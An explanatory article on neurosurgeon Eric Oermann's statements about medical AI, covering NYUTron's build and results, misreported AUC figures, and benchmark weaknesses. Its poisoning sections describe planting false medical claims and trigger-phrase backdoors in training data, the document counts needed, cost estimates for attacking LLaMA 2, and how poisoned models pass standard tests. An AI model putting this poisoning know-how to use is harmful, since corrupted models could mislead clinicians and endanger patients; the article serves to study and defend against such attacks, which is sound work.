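# Eric Oermann's public statements on the safety and reliability of AI in medicine

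## Who Eric Oermann is and what NYUTron does

Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. He builds language models for hospitals and also warns about their use in medicine. In June 2023 his group published NYUTron, a program that predicts what will happen to hospital patients from their doctors' notes. In NYU Langone's press release, *NYUTron Designed to Smooth Hospital Operations for Better Patient Care*, Oermann said that large language models make "smart hospitals" "not only a possibility, but a reality". He was more guarded in January 2025, when a study came out on how false medical text in training data affects a model. In an NYU Langone article for physicians, he said he hoped such models would become "trusted clinical adjuncts", but added, "Until then, better safeguards need to be developed."

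The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different programs. NYUTron reads a hospital's own notes and returns a prediction. The warning is about models that write answers and are trained on unchecked text from the web. Oermann had already made this distinction in 2023, when he spoke to Costa for *NYU, NVIDIA Collaborate on Large Language Model to Predict Patient Readmission*, a post for the chipmaker NVIDIA, which worked with NYU on the project. He said most of the talk was about "gargantuan, general-purpose models" and "messy datasets", whereas his team used "medium-sized models trained on highly refined data". "Highly refined" is a generous description, because apart from leaving out notes that were empty, invalid or derived from billing, the team used the text much as clinicians had written it.

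According to Fordham University's *Eric Oermann*, Oermann is an associate professor at NYU's medical school, where his fields are neurosurgery, radiology and data science, and directs the Health AI Research Lab at NYU Langone. NYU Langone's *Eric K. Oermann, MD* lists a medical degree from Georgetown in 2013, a machine learning fellowship at Verily (Alphabet's life sciences company), and a neurosurgical residency at Mount Sinai completed in 2020. The 2023 release also disclosed that Oermann held equity in Artisight, which makes software for running healthcare organisations. That interest is relevant to a claim about smart hospitals, though it does not make the claim wrong.

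### Why start from doctors' notes

A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict missing or next words, and can then adapt to other tasks. Training usually starts with pretraining, a general stage in which the model predicts words in unlabelled text and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve later predictions. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of one task or from one place. Each fine-tuning example for a prediction task includes the right answer.

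Hospitals had prediction software long before any of this. Most of it needs structured data, meaning facts that already sit in the cells of a table. A standard rule for readmission, LACE, uses four: how long the patient stayed, whether the admission was an emergency, how many chronic illnesses the patient has, and how often the patient visited an emergency department in the previous six months. Getting such facts out of a hospital's records in usable form takes work, and this is one reason why most medical prediction models never reach a patient. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, the NYUTron paper in the journal *Nature*, call this the last-mile problem. (Lavender Jiang, a doctoral student, was the lead author and Oermann the senior author of 28, so the paper's claims are the group's, while the quotations are Oermann's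 own.)

In Healthcare Innovation's *Q&A*, Oermann explained why he started with clinical notes, the free text that doctors write in a patient's electronic health record. When someone in the hospital asks for a model to predict something, he said, finding or building the right table entries is a "multi-month process". Yet every encounter with a patient already produces text that describes what the modellers are looking for. Oermann argued that using this text as a "universal source of medical information" avoids most of the searching. He gave the example of nursing leadership asking for a model of how well nourished patients are, and said he would not know where to begin with any other approach.

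Costa reported that after building the readmission model, the team produced four more predictors in about a week. This is some evidence for the time saved, but it doesn't show whether the predictions are good or help anyone.

### How the team built it

The team first collected 7.25 million notes, written between January 2011 and May 2020, on 387,144 patients from four NYU Langone hospitals. The press release gave 336,000 patients, but the paper's figure is preferable. The notes came from physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, included radiology reports, and totaled 4.1 billion words.

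The next step was pretraining, in which the software hid a random 15% of the words or word fragments in the notes and the model had to fill them in. For example, given "patient denies chest" and a blank, a good model ranks "pain" as a likely answer. The model could use the words on both sides of the gap, as in BERT, the older Google design that NYUTron follows. NYUTron does not chat or compose text. With 109 million parameters, it was small even for 2023, and pretraining took three weeks on 24 graphics processors.

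For fine-tuning, the team replaced the part of the model that fills in blanks with a new output layer that sorts notes into categories. It then trained a separate version for each of five tasks, using notes from roughly 55,000 to 414,000 patients depending on the task. The correct answers came from the hospital's records, so nobody had to label the notes by hand. A patient counted as readmitted if an admission note appeared within 30 days of discharge, and as having died if the record listed the discharge status as "expired".

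NYUTron accepts at most 512 word fragments at a time, and for prediction the team cut longer notes off at that point. The discharge notes in the readmission data averaged about 960 words, so for a typical patient the model received about half the note at best.

The last step was connecting the model to the live record system. When a doctor signs a discharge summary, the record software sends the text to a dedicated server, where the model calculates the patient's risk of readmission. The system then stores the result and emails it to the doctor. By June 2023, Costa wrote, the model had processed more than 50,000 discharges.

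### The results on past records

The team scored each version on notes written after its training data ended, because a model in use is always applied to patients who come later. This was a sound choice, though it lowered the score. On readmission, the score was 84.1% for notes from the same years as the training data and 80.2% for later ones.

The measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. For comparison, the team fed structured data into a conventional machine learning model.

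| Task | When NYUTron predicts | AUC | Gain over the older model | What the older model used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Discharge | 79.9% | 5.36% | The four LACE items |
| Death in hospital | Admission | 94.9% | 7.43% | Parts of two intensive-care scores |
| Length of stay, in four bands | Admission | 78.7% | 12.3% | Age, type of admission, procedure and similar |
| Other illnesses, as a banded index | Admission | 89.4% | No comparison | Not applicable |
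| Insurance denial | Admission | 87.2% | 14.7% | Claim-form items such as age and insurer |

The AUC ranged from 78.7% to 94.9%, and NYUTron beat the older model on every task that had one. How impressive the gains are depends on how good the older model was. For predicting deaths, it drew on two established intensive-care scores, but the team could not find several of their inputs in the records, including urine output, whether the patient was on a ventilator, and the standard score for level of consciousness. The 7.43% gain is therefore over a cut-down version of those scores. Oermann could fairly reply that missing table entries are the problem he set out to avoid.

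In the readmission experiments, NYUTron and the LACE model performed about equally well with 100 or 1,000 labelled examples, but NYUTron did better with more. NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled notes to reach an AUC of 75%, while the same design without pretraining needed 100,000. Medical language in the pretraining text seems to have mattered more than NYU's own notes, at least when there was plenty of data for fine-tuning. A model whose pretraining included clinical notes from the University of Florida matched NYUTron's AUC of 80.1% after full fine-tuning at NYU, while models pretrained on web pages, books and biomedical articles scored two or three points lower.

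### "Smart hospitals" in 2023 and since

Oermann overstated these results with his phrase about smart hospitals. In June 2023 only one of the five predictions, readmission, was running in the hospitals, and the other four had been tested only on past records. He sounded much less sure in an undated Owkin profile, *Eric Oermann, MD*, where he said "we've still seen fairly marginal real-world impact" from AI in healthcare and hoped for last-mile results within ten years. The profile is probably later than the 2023 release, since it lists him as an associate professor and the release lists him as an assistant professor.

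NYUTron is now an old model, and Oermann's group has described a much larger successor, Lang1, in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In early 2026, NYU's student newspaper reported on a tool that still uses NYUTron to predict which patients will need a nursing facility after they leave hospital (Washington Square News, 2026). A general-purpose model first condenses the admission note into a short risk summary, and NYUTron then makes its prediction from that summary. NYU Langone has since offered the tool as an option in its record system for internal medicine patients.

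That tool's headline accuracy is 88%. Whether that is good depends on how many of the 1,000 test patients went to a nursing facility. About 15% of NYU Langone's inpatients go to one. If the test group had the same proportion, a rule that predicted "home" for everybody would be right 85% of the time but useless.

### Did it find 95% of deaths, or 85%?

Coverage of NYUTron in 2023 had a similar problem with percentages, and there the numbers were plainly wrong. The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) covered the paper in Ahmed (2023), *'AI doctor' better at predicting patient outcomes, including death*. In the version printed by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, NYUTron had identified "an unnerving 95 per cent of people who died in hospital". NYU Langone's own release gave the figure as 85%. Freethink, a technology site, repeated the 85% and compared it with 78% for the traditional model.

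The *Nature* paper does not report either figure as a share of deaths found. Jiang and colleagues report an AUC of 94.9%, which AFP evidently rounded up and mistook for a share of patients. The 85% is harder to trace. NYU Langone described it as "a 7 percent improvement over standard methods", which matches the gain in AUC for deaths, so the 85% may well have been an AUC too, either misreported by mistake or taken from an earlier draft.

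An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, not the share of patients it finds. Teaching material from Albert Einstein College of Medicine considers every possible pairing of a patient who had the outcome with one who did not, and defines the AUC as how often the model gave the first patient a higher risk. To "identify" patients, someone must also choose a cut-off, a level of risk above which the system raises an alarm. With a cut-off of zero, the system finds 100% of deaths by flagging everyone, and with a high enough cut-off it finds none, but the AUC is 94.9% in both cases.

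The cut-off strongly affects how many deaths the model catches and how many false alarms it raises. In the closely related Lang1 data, Jiang and colleagues counted deaths in just under 2% of admissions, or about 190 in every 10,000. The following rough estimates use that rate and assume that the model's scores for patients who die and patients who survive follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 94.9%. (The real scores may not follow this pattern.) A strict cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of survivors would catch 94 of the 190 deaths and raise 98 false alarms. A looser one that wrongly flags 5% of survivors would catch 142 deaths and raise about 490 false alarms. To catch the 95% of deaths that AFP reported, the hospital would have to accept false alarms for a quarter of all survivors, nearly 2,500 people, which a doctor would not expect from reading "95% of deaths identified".

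The other press figures reflect the same confusion. AFP reported that NYUTron correctly estimated 79% of patients' lengths of stay, 87% of insurance denials and 89% of cases with additional illnesses, but those are the rounded AUCs from the table. NYU Langone wrote that the program could predict 80% of readmissions, which is apparently also the AUC. In that case the error happened to make little difference, because NYUTron caught 82.3% of readmissions when the team tested it on live discharges in early 2022. The AUC in that test was 78.7%. The two numbers are close because the team had chosen a low cut-off, a predicted risk of 7%, to catch at least 80% of readmissions.

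NVIDIA's post also inflated the improvement on readmission, claiming an "accuracy improvement of more than 10 percent" over a state-of-the-art model. The improvement in the paper's main comparison, with LACE, was 5.36%. The paper also reports a 12.8% gain, but over a model that works from simple word counts. NYU Langone's account for physicians reported the results correctly, giving the range of 78.7% to 94.9% and calling it an AUC.

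## False medical information in training data

Oermann has warned that large language models (LLMs) can pick up false medical information from their training data. He argues that developers need vast amounts of text to train these models and that much of it is unverified, so false statements can get in by accident or because somebody put them there. Because a false medical answer can harm a patient, he says safeguards should come before wide use. In NYU Langone's article for physicians, he said that "LLMs heavily rely on unverified training data" and that this "makes them vulnerable to low-quality, and sometimes inaccurate, information". The article also quotes him directly on deliberate attacks, danger to patients and the need for better safeguards, but it paraphrases him on the need for vast data and on having safeguards ready before wide adoption.

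He is right about the quantity. Meta's LLaMA 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the technology site TechSpot. That is several hundred times the amount of text used to train NYUTron.

### How much of the text is unchecked

Whether models rely "heavily" on the open web is harder to assess, because it depends on the data set. Oermann's group worked with the Pile, a public collection of training text that includes biomedical papers as well as web pages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the data came from unmoderated web sources, so most came from sources with at least some human moderation. Newer collections draw much more on the open web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available in one recent collection,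 Dolma 3, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders cannot check the data behind many commercial models because developers do not always disclose their sources, according to a Lancet piece reposted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

Moderated text can also be wrong. TechSpot notes that PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, still contains tests and treatments that doctors have abandoned. Developers filter their training data, but Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) observe in *Layer of Truth* that the filters look for things like spam and toxic language. A false paragraph about a drug would probably get through if it were calm and well written.

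### Accident, attack and invention

A model can give a false medical answer for different reasons. It may have learned a myth that was already circulating online, which the NYU team calls "incidental" poisoning. It may have learned a falsehood that someone planted for models to learn, which is data poisoning in the strict sense. Or it may have made the falsehood up, which researchers call hallucination. This can happen even with accurate training text, because the model produces plausible words without checking them against anything. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (2026) draws similar distinctions and adds that models often give an old myth a scientific-sounding explanation, which makes it more persuasive.

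Cleaning the training data would help against myths and planted text, but it would not stop a model from generating false claims that were not in the data. Checking the finished answer could in principle catch all three kinds of error.

Oermann emphasized deliberate attacks, saying, "Imagine a scenario where false information is deliberately injected into the training dataset". His group simulated such an attack in its study, and neither NYU Langone nor the news reports on the study describe a real one against a medical model. Incidental poisoning is the easier part of his premise to defend because it needs no attacker.

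### What the 2025 study found

The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, with Daniel Alber, a medical student at New York University, as first author. The team picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and replaced a small part of the Pile with medical misinformation. According to New Scientist's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI* (2025), the team then trained six models on the altered data. Medical experts reviewed 5,400 samples of the models' writing, and the team compared the results with those of one model trained on clean data.

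In the first experiments, the false text made up 0.5% or 1% of either the whole data set or only the material on the targeted topics; news reports differ on which. The corrupted models produced more harmful content, including on medical subjects that the team had not targeted. Their false claims included that covid-19 vaccines and antidepressants are ineffective, and that metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, also treats asthma. The metoprolol claim is dangerous to patients because drugs of its class can narrow the airways.

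The team then tested much smaller amounts of false text, this time only about vaccines. When it made up 0.01% of the training data, more than 10% of answers contained wrong information, as Ars Technica reported in *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* (2025). At a tenth of that amount, 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion, more than 7% of answers were still harmful.

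In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* (2025), Tangermann quotes the paper's summary of the 0.001% result, "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". It is unclear from the news reports whether this means 4.8 percentage points or a relative increase of 4.8%. If a clean model gave harmful answers 10% of the time, an increase of 4.8 points would raise the rate to 14.8%, enough to worry any hospital, but a relative increase of 4.8% would raise it only to about 10.5%, which would be hard to notice.

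All of the false text concerned vaccines, so it made up a larger share of the material on that subject than 0.001%. The 60 topics came up more than 14 million times in the Pile, or roughly 230,000 times each on average. If vaccines were about as common as the average topic, the 2,000 false articles would amount to nearly 1% of the mentions of vaccines, which is hundreds of times higher than 0.001%. This is a rough estimate, since one article can mention a topic several times.

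Another weakness is that the study used only one clean model as a baseline. Two models trained on equally clean data will differ somewhat by chance, and one baseline is not enough to measure by how much.

### Which models did the team corrupt?

According to New Scientist, the researchers corrupted six models of their own, similar in architecture to GPT-3, an older OpenAI design. NYU Langone's article incorrectly says that they injected misinformation into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". For LLaMA 2, the team only estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. New Scientist's figure of under $1,000 for the largest models is the same kind of estimate.

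The LLaMA 2 estimate of 40,000 appears to be the NYU experiment's 2,000 multiplied by 20, because LLaMA 2 had 20 times as much training data. This assumes that an attacker must supply a fixed share of the training text, which later research has questioned.

### Does the number of false documents matter, or the share?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of at least one kind of attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 documents were enough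 to do this, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

A trigger phrase is a special case because nothing else in the training data contradicts it, whereas a false claim about vaccines appears alongside many true ones. If false medical claims did work the same way as trigger phrases, an attacker would need far fewer than the 40,000 articles in the LLaMA 2 estimate, and Oermann's concern would grow as training sets grow.

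Churina and colleagues tested how true and false statements compete in training. They took existing models of up to 7 billion parameters and continued their training on mixtures of true and false statements about 52 well-established facts. With 10% of the statements false, the models favoured the false answer in 5–9% of cases. With half of them false, the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it passed 55%. Common facts shifted more than specialised ones in these tests, where the mixture was the same for every fact. On the web, rare diseases may still be the most exposed, because there is little correct text about them to outweigh false claims.

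The NYU researchers planted false facts, as in Churina's work, but did so during pretraining, as Souly and colleagues did with their trigger. There is good evidence that small amounts of planted text can change a model, but it is still unknown how many articles it would take to change what a large commercial model writes about vaccines.

Commercial models also go through more training after pretraining, including instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of helpful answers. In the NYU study, this training did not remove the effect, and neither did careful prompting or giving the model documents to consult. Graf and colleagues had a more hopeful result when they planted preferences for one company over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. However, they tested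 company preferences rather than medical beliefs, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their attack would survive such training.

### From a false answer to a harmed patient

Oermann said the group focused on medicine because "misinformation can have life-threatening consequences for patients". This is plausible, but the study measured harmful text, not harm to patients. Such text can injure a patient only if someone acts on it or another program uses it in a decision.

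Training a model on false statements can change its answers in direct tests much more than it changes decisions made using the model. In an October 2026 experiment reported in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each fact. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then had a simple program choose a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's yes-or-no answers. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

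This is only partly reassuring, because the program also made other mistakes, which lowered its overall accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points. When the researchers halved the number of false statements, some facts passed the direct test but still led to wrong choices. In one small model, such facts accounted for 26 of the 63 choices that switched from the true capital to the false one. Results about capitals may not carry over to prescriptions, but this one suggests that a hospital could not judge a model safe just by asking it whether metoprolol treats asthma.

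### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Oermann's group proposed a safeguard that checks a model's answers, regardless of what the model learned. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as "this drug treats this disease". The software picks out the medical terms in an answer and the relations stated between them, then looks for those relations in the graph. From the sentence about metoprolol, it would extract the claim that metoprolol treats asthma, find no such relation, and flag the claim.

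The method works with any model, runs on ordinary consumer hardware in close to real time, and lets a doctor see which claim failed. NYU Langone reported that in a simulation, the method caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

Sensitivity alone does not show how often the check raises a false alarm. For that one needs the precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Artsi and colleagues report an F1 score of 85.7%, and F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a fixed way:

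F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.803

The precision was therefore about 80%, meaning that about one flag in five was false. Artsi and colleagues report a precision of 81.3%, but that would give an F1 of 86.3%, so it is probably a misprint.

In a hospital, the share of false flags would almost certainly be higher than the test's one in five, which would be tolerable. Precision depends on how common harmful content is, and a test of this kind needs plenty of it. If, for illustration, half of the test items were harmful, the scores would imply that the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. If the same check screened 10,000 items of which only 100 were harmful, it would catch 92 of them and raise more than 2,200 false alarms, and doctors would soon stop reading the warnings.

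The check is also limited by its graph. It will flag a correct statement about a newly approved treatment until somebody updates the graph, and it will pass an outdated statement if the old relation is still there. Where specialists disagree, the graph has to include one view or leave the matter out. Many dangerous errors involve no false relation. An answer can name the right drug for the disease but give ten times the right dose, or fail to mention that the patient is allergic to it. One of the team's examples was a made-up study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. Surgeons do perform some brain operations on awake patients with local anaesthetic, and a list of simple relations may not distinguish this practice from the false claim.

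Oermann said that the framework "could provide robust protection for medical LLMs", but Alber told New Scientist that it was more of a temporary patch than a complete solution. The figures support Alber's view. The paper they co-wrote was also more cautious than Oermann, who hoped for "trusted clinical adjuncts". In the passage Tangermann quotes, it says that nobody should use these models for diagnosis or treatment until better safeguards exist.

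### False claims in the prompt

False information can also reach a model after training, in text from a user or a hospital system. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a Mount Sinai press release, describes a February 2026 study in which researchers gave nine leading models more than a million prompts. The prompts came from real discharge summaries with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, said that what matters for the models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

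Mount Sinai's test put false text in prompts, whereas the NYU study put it in training data, so the Mount Sinai result does not confirm the NYU one. Poisoned training data changes the model itself, so anyone who asks about the subject may get the false answer, while a false line in a prompt affects only that exchange. A model with flawless training data could still fail Mount Sinai's test by going along with the false text it was given. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) found this behaviour in models, which produced medical misinformation on request even when they had the knowledge to recognise the error.

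Mount Sinai's result supports Oermann's conclusion that safeguards should come first, but for a different and possibly more urgent reason than the one he gave. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) argues that, for tools that look up documents or act on a user's behalf, malicious instructions in the material they take in are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. Ordinary mistakes in that material can also affect a tool's output. In NYU Langone's own nursing-facility tool, an error in the admission note could pass through the summary into NYUTron's prediction.

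## Why high test scores can mislead

Developers usually show that a medical language model is good by testing it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. The most familiar one in medicine is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Models now do very well on it. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on a sample of MedQA, and in English both Claude Opus 4.8 and o4-mini scored 98.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 92.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88.0%. Every score is a multiple of 1/75, so the sample probably had only 75 questions, and eight of them would account for the whole gap between the best and worst of these four models. Since o4-mini, a small model from 2025, beat GPT-5.4, the test is no longer much help in judging which strong model is better.

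Oermann and his colleagues have published three findings that give hospitals reason to distrust high test scores. Benchmark scores did not show that a model had picked up false medical claims. Models lost accuracy on MedQA when the researchers added one irrelevant sentence to each question. General-purpose models with plenty of medical knowledge were poor at predicting what would happen to hospital patients. A better exam could fix one of these problems without fixing the other two.

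### Poisoned models passed the exams

In the data-poisoning study, the corrupted models wrote more harmful text than the clean one but did about as well on standard medical tests. NYU Langone reported that the most popular open benchmarks "were unable to detect the poisoned models".

This result is to be expected when the exam is broad and the attack is narrow, although NYU Langone called it unexpected. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 questions concern vaccines, and that poisoning makes a model miss three it would have answered correctly. Its score falls by only 0.3 percentage points, which nobody would notice. Medical reviewers also judged text that the models had written, whereas an exam lists the right answer among the options. A model may pick the right answer from a list and still write something false without one.

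The effect was also small at the lowest dose, 0.001% false text. Carew gives a p-value of 0.038 for the rise in inaccurate responses, which means that if the poisoning had done nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. Reviewers who were looking for harmful content barely detected the change, so a general exam was unlikely to detect it. A hospital worried about poisoning would need to test the model on subjects an attacker is likely to choose and let it answer in its own words.

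### One irrelevant sentence

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin et al., April 2025) introduced MedDistractQA, an altered version of MedQA. Oermann was the paper's senior author. For each question, the researchers took a medical term from one of the wrong answers and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write a sentence that used the term but had no bearing on the case. In one version of the test, the sentence is a joke or figure of speech. In the other, it gives a medical detail about somebody else, such as an aunt whose fish had a heart attack.

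One question describes a six-year-old boy with two days of painful, frequent urination and cloudy, red urine, and asks what kind of virus is responsible. The likely cause is an adenovirus, which has double-stranded DNA and is known to cause bloody bladder infections in children. The researchers added to the question that the patient had joked about a mystery novel with "a plot as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o called this "a direct clue" and chose the virus with single-stranded DNA. In the same answer, it noted that this virus, parvovirus, does not usually cause urinary infections.

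Across 29 models, the worst loss was 17.9 percentage points. On average, proprietary models lost 3.8 points with the jokes and 3.7 with the bystanders, general-purpose open models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost 10.9 and 10.6, and three open models with extra medical training lost 10.0 and 9.0. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

The team also had software search *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, for the paragraph most similar to each question and add it to the prompt. Most models did worse, with changes ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. This is a fair warning about careless retrieval, but the search was crude. Lower-ranked paragraphs worked about as well as the top one, which suggests that the similarity ranking was a poor guide to what would help.

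It is uncertain how far the result applies to a clinic. GPT-4o's answer about the boy resembles the reasoning of a practised exam candidate, who knows that examiners seldom include a sentence for no reason. Doctors' notes are full of irrelevant detail, and a model may treat them differently. Each added sentence also pointed to a wrong answer on the list, which made it more misleading than ordinary irrelevant detail. On the other hand, a real note may contain dozens of irrelevant details where the test had one. The researchers did not give the altered questions to doctors, so their contrast with human clinicians is an assumption, although the novel would probably mislead few doctors.

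The same paper also has good evidence for the value of exam scores. Models that did better on the original MedQA saw their scores fall less when distracted, and the original score accounted for 58% of the variation in losses with the jokes and 49% with the bystanders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, were among the most robust. A hospital using only MedQA scores would therefore have done fairly well at picking the models that were hardest to distract.

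### Distraction in later tests

Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that language models "natively lack the logical mechanisms" for separating relevant from irrelevant clinical information. But the proprietary models lost less than four points, which is little evidence for such a broad conclusion, and later work on open models gives a different explanation.

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026), a study from Kyung Hee University in South Korea, tested nine open models on MedDistractQA and found that their scores fell by 7.2 to 13.1 points. In the three models the researchers examined most closely, an instruction to ignore irrelevant content changed scores by at most 1.1 points. The researchers then compared each model's internal representation of every sentence with its representation of the rest of the case. When a distracting sentence had turned a right answer into a wrong one, that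 sentence was the worst fit in the case 78% to 93% of the time. The models' representations therefore contained information that could have been used to identify the sentence as out of place, but the sentence still affected their answers. The researchers wrote software that blocked the sentence with the most influence on the answer if it also fitted badly. This raised MedDistractQA scores by 5.0 to 10.7 points but lowered scores on unaltered MedQA questions by 1.5 to 2.1 points. The method requires access to the inside of the model, which a hospital that rents one from OpenAI or Google does not have.

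*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test that included stronger models. The models had to say whether a chest X-ray was normal when also given up to five old reports on unrelated matters, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan. With five reports, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%. The reports were a milder distraction than the sentences in MedDistractQA because they weren't written to suggest a wrong answer.

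When the researchers replaced the patient's clinical text with that of someone with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83% to 18% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. Both models had scored 83% from the text alone, so a model that followed the swapped text would be right about 17% of the time. The better models of 2025 had become good at ignoring irrelevant text, but they still followed a wrong record over the image. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

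### Removing the right answer or the picture

Researchers outside NYU have found other changes that lower high scores. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a paper in *JAMA Network Open* in which Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right answer in 68 of them. On those 68, accuracy fell by 8.8 points for DeepSeek-R1 (a net loss of 6 questions), 16.2 for o3-mini (11), 36.8 for GPT-4o (25) and 38.2 for Llama 3.3 (26). The change probably makes the questions harder for people too, since ruling out every other option takes more knowledge than recognising a familiar answer. That would explain some of the drop, but not why models with similar exam scores differ so much.

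In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research removed the images from 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 37.7%, which fell to 32.0% when the researchers shuffled the options, so part of its success seems to have come from the position of the answers. Some of the questions may also have been in its training data, because many are publicly available online. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mostly because it declined to answer, which the benchmark counted as a failure even though it is the right response when an X-ray is missing.

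Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did better than older ones even under these conditions, so the rise in scores reflects some real improvement as well as better exam technique.

Changing the language can affect scores more than any of these alterations. On the MedQA questions in *HealMed*, the open model Qwen3-32B, in its reasoning mode, fell from 89.3% in English to 36.0% in Zulu. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 98.7% to 78.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash only from 94.7% to 92.0%. A clinic in Durban with Zulu-speaking patients could not have used the English scores to choose among these models.

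### Medical knowledge and hospital predictions

The third finding concerns the choice of task. A model can know a lot of medicine and still be unable to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital within a month. To test this, Oermann's group built ReMedE (Realistic Medical Evaluation) from 668,331 notes in NYU Langone's records, covering the same five tasks as NYUTron. The main results use notes from 2024, which are later than anything in the group's own training data.

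The group's entry was Lang1, which it trained from scratch on NYU's clinical notes and text from the web. Unlike NYUTron, a single Lang1 model can handle all five tasks, by answering multiple-choice questions about a note. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues report these averages across the five tasks:

| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on NYU examples | Average AUC | Lowest and highest task |
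|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | Yes | 85.2% | 76.7%, 95.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | Yes, by a lighter method | 80.5% | 70.4%, 91.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | No | 72.5% | 60.4%, 94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Yes | 72.4% | 64.4%, 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | No | 59.5% | 49.4%, 69.8% |

DeepSeek R1's average hides a large difference between tasks. It scored 94.2% on predicting deaths, only 1.7 points behind Lang1, without any training on NYU's records. On the other four tasks it averaged about 67%, against about 83% for Lang1. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the signs of approaching death are well described in the medical literature, which general models are trained on. Insurance denials and lengths of stay depend more on how insurers and a particular hospital behave, and there is little about that on the web. These differences between tasks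 support the group's argument better than the averages do.

### How fair was the comparison?

The most striking gaps in the table are between a model that had practised the tasks and models that had not. Before fine-tuning, Lang1 scored close to guessing or below it, so it would have lost to DeepSeek R1. After fine-tuning, its lead shrinks from 12.7 points to 4.7 when the 70-billion-parameter model is fine-tuned too. Even that comparison favoured Lang1, because the team adjusted all of Lang1's parameters but, to save memory, used a method called low-rank adaptation on the other model, which trains only a small number of added parameters.

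Jiang and colleagues defend the comparison with untuned models on the grounds that many hospitals can buy access to a commercial model but cannot fine-tune one. The comparison is a reasonable guide to what such a hospital should expect on the first day, but it does not show that general-purpose models are incapable of the work.

Clinical pretraining helped. Llama 3.2, which is about the same size as Lang1-1B and was fine-tuned the same way, scored 12.8 points lower. But on readmission, where the team had up to 362,259 labelled notes, a version of Lang1 with no pretraining came within 4.7 points of the pretrained one. With that many examples, most of the model's performance came from fine-tuning on the labels. Lang1 also scored only slightly higher on average than NYUTron, a model about a tenth of its size.

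GPT-4o's score is probably too low because of how it was measured. For most models, the team could rank patients by the probability of each answer, but it could not do this for GPT-4o, so it asked each question ten times and counted the answers. This gives only eleven possible levels of risk. A patient whom GPT-4o would put at a 5% risk of death gets ten "no" answers about 60% of the time, and so ties with most of the patients at 1%. Such ties pull an AUC towards 50%.

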